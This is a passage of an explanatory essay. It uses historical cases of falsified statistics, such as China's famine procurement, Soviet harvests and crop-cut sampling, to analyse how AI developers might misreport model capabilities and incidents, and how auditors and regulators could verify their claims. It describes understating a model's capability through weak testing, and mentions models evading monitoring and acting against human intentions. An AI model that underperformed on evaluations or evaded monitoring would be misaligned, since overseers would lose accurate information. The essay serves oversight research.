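| Left to eat after a poor harvest | 84 | 96 | 120 |

A poor harvest still yields 300 tonnes, exactly what the three places need in total. But the city gets 20 tonnes more than it needs, and the place with the best farmland has the worst shortage. Everybody in the example is honest, and the government treats all three places as equally important.

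Meng and colleagues estimate that this kind of procurement explains 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths. They also estimated harvests from weather, land and population instead of official figures from the time, so that false statistics would not distort the result.

Fan and colleagues reply that the system was not usually so rigid. After the floods of 1954, Beijing cut procurement in Hubei province from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent grain there. Procurement followed the harvest in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. They take this as a sign that false information, not the procedure, stopped the system from adjusting. They date the start of Beijing's systematic relief to 1961, while Meng and colleagues date it to the summer of 1960.

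The studies also differ on the food supply. He and Wu find that counties kept an average of less than 165 kilograms of grain per person a year during the famine. Meng and colleagues' estimate for 1959 works out to about 237 kilograms. Part of the gap may be because Meng and colleagues count grain that the state sold back to villages, while He and Wu apparently don't. If He and Wu are right, the countryside as a whole was short of food, and unequal distribution explains less of the famine.

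Other estimates are hard to compare. An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, attribute about 52 percent of the collapse in grain output to excessive procurement, which left farmers too weak to work, and 29 percent to moving labour and other resources out of farming. These are shares of lost output, not of deaths. He and Wu also cite an estimate by Kasahara and Li that deaths above the normal level in 1960 would have been 27 percent lower under the 1957 procurement policy.

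None of these percentages measures false reporting alone, and they can't be added, because an ambitious leader, a false report and a fixed quota could all have contributed to the same death. After the famine, the central government blamed local officials for misleading it, an explanation that suited it. False reports seem to explain best why Beijing exported grain and reduced grain planting while people starved. The inflexible quotas better explain why so many of the dead lived in the most productive regions.

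### Soviet grain and Uzbek cotton

In the Soviet Union, the central government itself inflated the harvest figures. From the 1930s, it published the "biological yield", an estimate of the grain standing in the fields, rather than the smaller amount that reached the barns after losses in harvesting and transport. In October 1952, Georgy Malenkov, one of the country's most senior leaders, announced a harvest of about 130 million tonnes and declared the grain problem solved. Six years later, Nikita Khrushchev put the true figure at about 92 million.

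The higher estimate served as propaganda and also increased what collective farms owed the state, because they gave it a share of the estimated crop in return for the use of its tractors. As in China, farmers had to deliver grain based on a larger harvest than they had brought in.

Soviet Uzbekistan later deceived Moscow in the other direction. In the 1970s and early 1980s, Moscow kept demanding more cotton, and officials under the republic's leader, Sharof Rashidov, reported cotton that nobody had grown, which Moscow then paid for. The missing deliveries should have been discovered at textile mills in other republics, but managers there took bribes to sign for them. A second record is a weak check on false reports if the person who keeps it can share in the proceeds.

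### Cutting and weighing the crop

A government can have somebody cut and weigh part of a crop instead of asking farmers or officials how much grain a field produced. Indian statisticians developed ways to do this on a large scale in the 1930s and 1940s. Until then, officials in much of India had judged the crop largely by eye. Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, who founded the Indian Statistical Institute in Calcutta, began with jute in Bengal in 1937. P. V. Sukhatme ran surveys of wheat in northern India from 1943.

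A typical survey goes through these steps:

1. Statisticians divide a region into areas, such as districts, so that the sample covers all of them.
2. In each area, they draw villages at random from a complete list.
3. In each of those villages, they draw fields at random from those growing the crop.
4. A crew goes to a randomly chosen point in each field and marks out a plot of a fixed size.
5. The crew harvests everything in the plot, then threshes, dries and weighs the grain.
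6. Statisticians calculate the average yield and multiply it by the area under the crop, which they measure separately.

Local officials can't improve the result by showing the crew their best field, and the statisticians can calculate the likely sampling error. Suppose the standard deviation of yields across fields is 40 percent of the average. With 400 fields drawn independently, the standard error is 40 ÷ √400, or 2 percent, so the estimate will usually be within 4 percent of the truth. The error is almost the same whether the region has ten thousand fields or ten million. Fields in the same village tend to have similar yields, so a real survey needs more than 400 fields for the same accuracy.

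Random sampling is also cheap. Mahalanobis calculated that it could be precise enough at about a tenth of the cost of a full count. It can also be more accurate. In Bengal in the 1940s, a sample survey of jute came much closer to the amounts later recorded in trade than the government's count of every plot, which was too low.

China nearly adopted the method just before the Great Leap. *Accepting difference, seeking common ground* (Ghosh 2016) describes how reports from 750,000 village cooperatives were overwhelming the country's statisticians. Where they couldn't count everything, they surveyed villages they considered typical. When Mahalanobis visited in June 1957, officials in the south told him the error in their surveys was barely 2 percent. He didn't believe it, because even the Soviet Union and the United States had errors of 12 to 15 percent. He recommended random sampling to Xue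 and to the premier, Zhou Enlai, and estimated that a national survey would eventually need 4,000 to 5,000 staff.

The Anti-Rightist Campaign began that month. In February, Wang Sihua, a deputy director of the statistics bureau, had called for national surveys on the Indian model. By September, Wang was reassuring colleagues that China had not stopped learning from the Soviet Union. Two Chinese statisticians still spent 1958 studying sampling in Calcutta, but by 1959 China had abruptly rejected the method, according to an interview with Ghosh published by the India China Institute.

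### How a crop survey can still go wrong

Mahalanobis and Sukhatme argued for years about how large the plots should be. Mahalanobis preferred small circles, often four feet in radius, while Sukhatme wanted rectangles of 33 by 16.5 feet, nearly eleven times as large. Small plots are quicker to cut, but mistakes at the edge affect the estimate more. If a crew includes plants up to two inches outside the line, it overstates the yield by about 8.5 percent with the circle and 3 percent with the rectangle. Taking more samples doesn't reduce this error, because every plot is wrong in the same direction.

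Crews can also skip a distant field and invent a number, or arrive after the farmer has started harvesting. Mahalanobis guarded against this by sending separate teams to independent random samples of the same area. If one team reports 20 percent more grain than the other and chance would explain only 5 percent, somebody has probably been careless or dishonest. The comparison doesn't reveal a mistake that both teams make.

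He also had supervisors who worked independently of the field crews. *Official Statistics in India* speculates that he took the idea from the *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on government, which recommended sending spies disguised as householders to check the accounts of village officers.

Even careful crop cuts measure the crop standing in the field, as the Soviet biological yield did, so a government that sets deliveries by them must subtract what farmers lose before the grain reaches the store. People can also have a stake in the results. India now uses crop cuts to settle crop insurance claims, so farmers have a reason to want low readings and insurers have a reason to want high ones.

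### Sampling a developer's records

The general lesson is that whoever does the measuring should gain nothing from the result, and what they measure should be chosen at random. A regulator that rated AI developers by how few incidents they reported would reward those that looked for incidents least. It would do better to rate them on what an outsider finds in randomly chosen logs, and use the developers' own reports to explain those findings. The people who test a model's capabilities should be similarly independent.

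China's experience also suggests that a developer's executives could sign a false report in good faith. If engineers, managers and lawyers each pass on 70 percent of the serious incidents they hear about, only about a third reach the chief executive. A larger fine for the company might make this worse if employees expected to be blamed for the bad news. An outside searcher should therefore work from the original logs, not from summaries that several layers of staff have approved.

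Serious incidents are harder to sample than wheat yields, because every field has a yield but very few agent sessions contain a serious incident. If one session in 10,000 contains one, a random sample of 400 sessions has only a 4 percent chance of including an incident. A reviewer would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance, and would also have to recognise the incident when reading it.

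Dividing the records into groups first, as the Indian surveys did with districts, could greatly reduce the work. Suppose hacking tests make up 1 percent of sessions but contain half of the incidents, and one hacking test in 200 contains an incident. Checking about 600 randomly chosen hacking tests would then give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one incident. The searcher would still need to sample the other sessions, because otherwise the developer would know which sessions nobody was checking.

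## Reporting how capable a model is

An AI developer can have reasons both to overstate and to understate what its model can do. High claims bring in money from customers and investors, while regulators and rivals give the developer reasons to make low ones. In China, these two motives were split between officials, who overstated the harvest, and farmers, who understated it.

### One statement, two audiences

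In 1989 the economists Tracy Lewis and David Sappington gave the name "countervailing incentives" to temptations that pull in opposite directions. For example, a firm whose regulator pays it according to its costs would like to exaggerate its cost per unit. But if firms with high unit costs usually have cheap plants, exaggerating the unit cost suggests that the firm's plant is cheap, and the regulator then pays less for it. Lewis and Sappington showed that a regulator can benefit from such a conflict and may even want to create one.

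Suppose a model scores 70 on a test marked out of 100, and only the developer knows this. Each point the developer claims is worth $2 million in sales, and each point it admits to a regulator costs it $1.5 million in safeguards and delays. If it can talk to customers and the regulator separately, it profits most by telling customers the score is 100 and the regulator that it is zero. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, deterring these lies takes a penalty of $20 million for each point overstated to customers and $15 million for each point understated to the regulator. If a single public statement reaches both audiences, each extra point brings in $2 million but costs $1.5 million, so the developer gains only $500,000 a point by exaggerating, and a penalty of $5 million a point is enough to deter it.

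Legal thresholds upset this balance because the full cost of safeguards applies as soon as a model reaches the threshold. Suppose safeguards cost nothing for a model that scores below 80 and $50 million for one that scores 80 or above. Without penalties for lying, every developer does best by claiming 79, whatever its model can do. A developer whose model scores 60 gains $38 million in sales by doing so. One whose model scores 82 loses $6 million in sales but saves $50 million on safeguards.

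### What a test can prove

Requiring evidence would stop developers from exaggerating. If someone else sets the questions and keeps them secret, a developer can't raise a model's score from 60 to 79, but it can easily lower one from 82 to 79 by giving the model poor instructions, too little time or no tools. Passing a test therefore proves that a model can do the task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it.

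Even honest testers can miss what a model can do. Suppose a model can break into a certain system once in every 50 attempts. Testers who try 20 times have a 67 percent chance of failing every time, whereas an attacker who tries a thousand times will almost certainly get in. The testers would need about 150 failures in a row to be 95 percent confident that the success rate was below one in 50. Even then, the result would apply only to the method they tried, and someone might soon find a better one.

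Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied this kind of one-sided evidence in 1986. In their model, the lies a party can tell depend on the truth, and this can make the revelation principle from the first section fail. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80, and a developer can understate a score by up to ten points without an outside tester noticing. The regulator wants strict safeguards only for the model that scores 80. If it sets the threshold at 80, that model's developer can claim 70 and avoid the safeguards. If it sets the threshold at 70, that developer can't claim a score below it. The developer of the middle model understates its score as 60 and avoids the safeguards, as the regulator intended.

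All three models get the right treatment, although one developer has lied. No rule under which everyone tells the truth could achieve this, because it would have to treat a claim of 70 leniently, and the developer of the strongest model could also claim 70. The revelation principle still holds if small lies can add up to large ones, so that a model that can pass for 70 can also pass for anything a model at 70 can pass for. That is probably more realistic when developers run their own tests. When outsiders run them, a regulator could reasonably set its threshold somewhat below the level that worries it.

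### What developers must disclose

California and the European Union both require developers to describe their models, though mostly in words.

| Duty | Main contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | Intended uses and restrictions; from large developers, also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The public, by the time of release |
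| California internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| EU technical documentation | Design, training, computing power, test methods and results | AI Office, on request |
| EU information for other companies | Capabilities and limitations | Companies that build products on the model |
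| EU notice of systemic risk | Evidence that a model has reached 10^25 operations | European Commission, within two weeks |

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, as long as they keep the full version for five years. In the EU, a provider whose model passes the computing threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, which gives it a direct reason to present test results that make the model look weak. The threshold itself is harder to manipulate, because testing a model badly doesn't change how much computing power was used to train it.

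*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach behind SB 53. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies then check their claims.

A dispute in September 2026 showed how much depends on the companies' own promises. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In May, OpenAI had published the safety framework that SB 53 requires, promising to rate each new model from one to three for four kinds of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview and later in full, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings. The Midas Project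 counted at least three violations.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. It had given Astra the older policy's highest rating for hacking, so it was not playing down that ability. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no category for loss of control, the danger that the year's incidents had made most prominent.

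Outsiders can tell when a rating is missing but can't easily check the accuracy of a published one. The maximum fine for three violations would be $3 million. Because the law holds companies to whatever they promise, it gives them a reason to promise less next time.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside check of a capability report so far concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR (2026) had already criticised the company's account of this when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It faulted the report's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

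METR looked much more closely from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

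METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

| METR's estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
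| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the speed-up look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

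Readers can't examine most of the evidence behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

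Anthropic's reason is plausible. Data on which research methods are working would help a competitor far more than news that Anthropic is moving quickly, although that news alone might lead a rival to speed up. But a developer that wanted to hide unwelcome evidence could give the same reason. Hiding it is harder because METR had the right to describe the redactions and published its main conclusions freely. Even so, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether it chose the right one.

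METR could also compare Anthropic's private statements with its public ones. In its published August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

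The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because the early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research in Anthropic's safety policy appears to be a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public statement looks like the invented developer's claim of 79. It matched the company's private central estimate, so it doesn't show bad faith, but it left out the doubt, and an omission like that is harder to penalise than a false number. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic's 186-page report with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose, but cautions that it might have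 left out the worst without saying so.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, in an amended S-1, the registration document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Its policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, so the company could acknowledge crossing the threshold without accepting that its August statement was wrong.

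An S-1 comes close to the single statement that reaches two audiences. Investors may welcome fast progress, but regulators, journalists and rivals can read the filing too. American securities law makes a company liable for both exaggerations and material omissions in an S-1, while the fines under SB 53 are small. That could explain why the filing went further than the August report. But METR's findings were already public by then, so Anthropic would have found it awkward to repeat the earlier wording to anyone.

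### Perplexity as a common measure

Developers could avoid some of these arguments if they all reported the same measurement. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that came next in a document. The cube root of their product is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

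Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures. Each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a set milestone. OpenAI published its own figures going back to GPT-3.5, and Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of its position. Twelve days later, on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's figures in return. So one developer's disclosure can prompt another's without a formal agreement, although commentators had also been pressing Anthropic to respond.

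In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well and can add a great deal of ability. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but scores 137 while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

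Kaplan also argues that a developer could very easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it trains, without making the model any weaker. This is the one-sided proof problem again, since good predictions of secret text are hard to fake but bad ones are easy to produce. A limit on perplexity would reward developers for producing bad predictions.

Perplexities reported by different developers are hard to compare because each developer divides text into chunks, called tokens, in its own way. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one developer's method divides the page into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the loss per token is 2 for the first model and 2.5 for the second, and their perplexities are about 7.4 and 12.2. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises this difficulty and notes that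 differences in training data also make comparisons hard. An outside body could avoid the token problem by measuring loss per character on fresh text that it kept secret, but it would still have to trust the developer to submit the real model at full strength.

A limit on perplexity might also lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to act against human intentions, and says there is evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* used models whose weights anyone can download to estimate how much progress a limit would not affect. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (52 percent, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75). If the leading companies'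 models behave similarly, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because companies would probably try harder to improve models in other ways.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what a government would want to know but much harder to measure. METR spent eleven weeks on the last one at one company and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. Perplexity becomes less trustworthy once a limit depends on it, but it is still worth publishing because a sudden change in one developer's figures would help outsiders decide where to look.

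### Checking the claims from outside

An evaluator with access to the model can try to get better results than the developer reported. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The pilot concerned the risk of models misbehaving inside the companies. Companies may find this risk easier to discuss openly than the pace of their research, which is closer to what competitors want to know.

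Access doesn't guarantee a true answer. After an earlier review of Anthropic in 2025, METR conceded that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. Evaluators also depend on developers to invite them back. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how much a given audit proves:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice, and the proposal recommends it for all of the most advanced systems.
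- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's own statements, and covers risks across the whole company. The proposal makes it a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** would take still less on trust, and at the highest level auditors could rule out significant deception. Neither is yet feasible.

Even an audit that is good by today's standards can't rule out that a determined developer has fooled the auditors. Some of the proposal's other rules would help. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming results the company had selected, much as crop surveyors choose their own fields. They would disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also attach expiry conditions to each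 finding, because a model can change within weeks. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, and so have an interest in its adoption.

The proposal also suggests handling redactions by giving the public a summary and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator. If Anthropic and METR had followed this rule in November, a government official could have examined the missing evidence without OpenAI seeing it.

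Some capabilities are too urgent to leave for the next audit. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a faster procedure. Dual-use capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, could help both attackers and defenders. Any developer or outsider who found evidence of one would report it to a coordinator, either voluntarily or because the law required it. The coordinator would pass the important reports to people who could analyse the danger and respond, so that defenders have as much time as possible before the capability becomes widespread.

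The coordinator would need to keep secrets and understand the reports. Kolt and colleagues say government recipients should have both abilities, as well as legal authority and independence. They suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field. Because outsiders could also send evidence, a developer that kept quiet about an ability would run some risk of an evaluator or customer reporting it first.

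A confidential notice should reduce a developer's fear of helping rivals, but customers won't see it either. The developer then has no commercial reason to claim that its model is highly capable, and may still fear that such a claim will bring more regulation. An agency could partly offset this incentive to understate capabilities by comparing each notice with what the developer has told customers and investors about the same model, and asking the developer to explain any difference.
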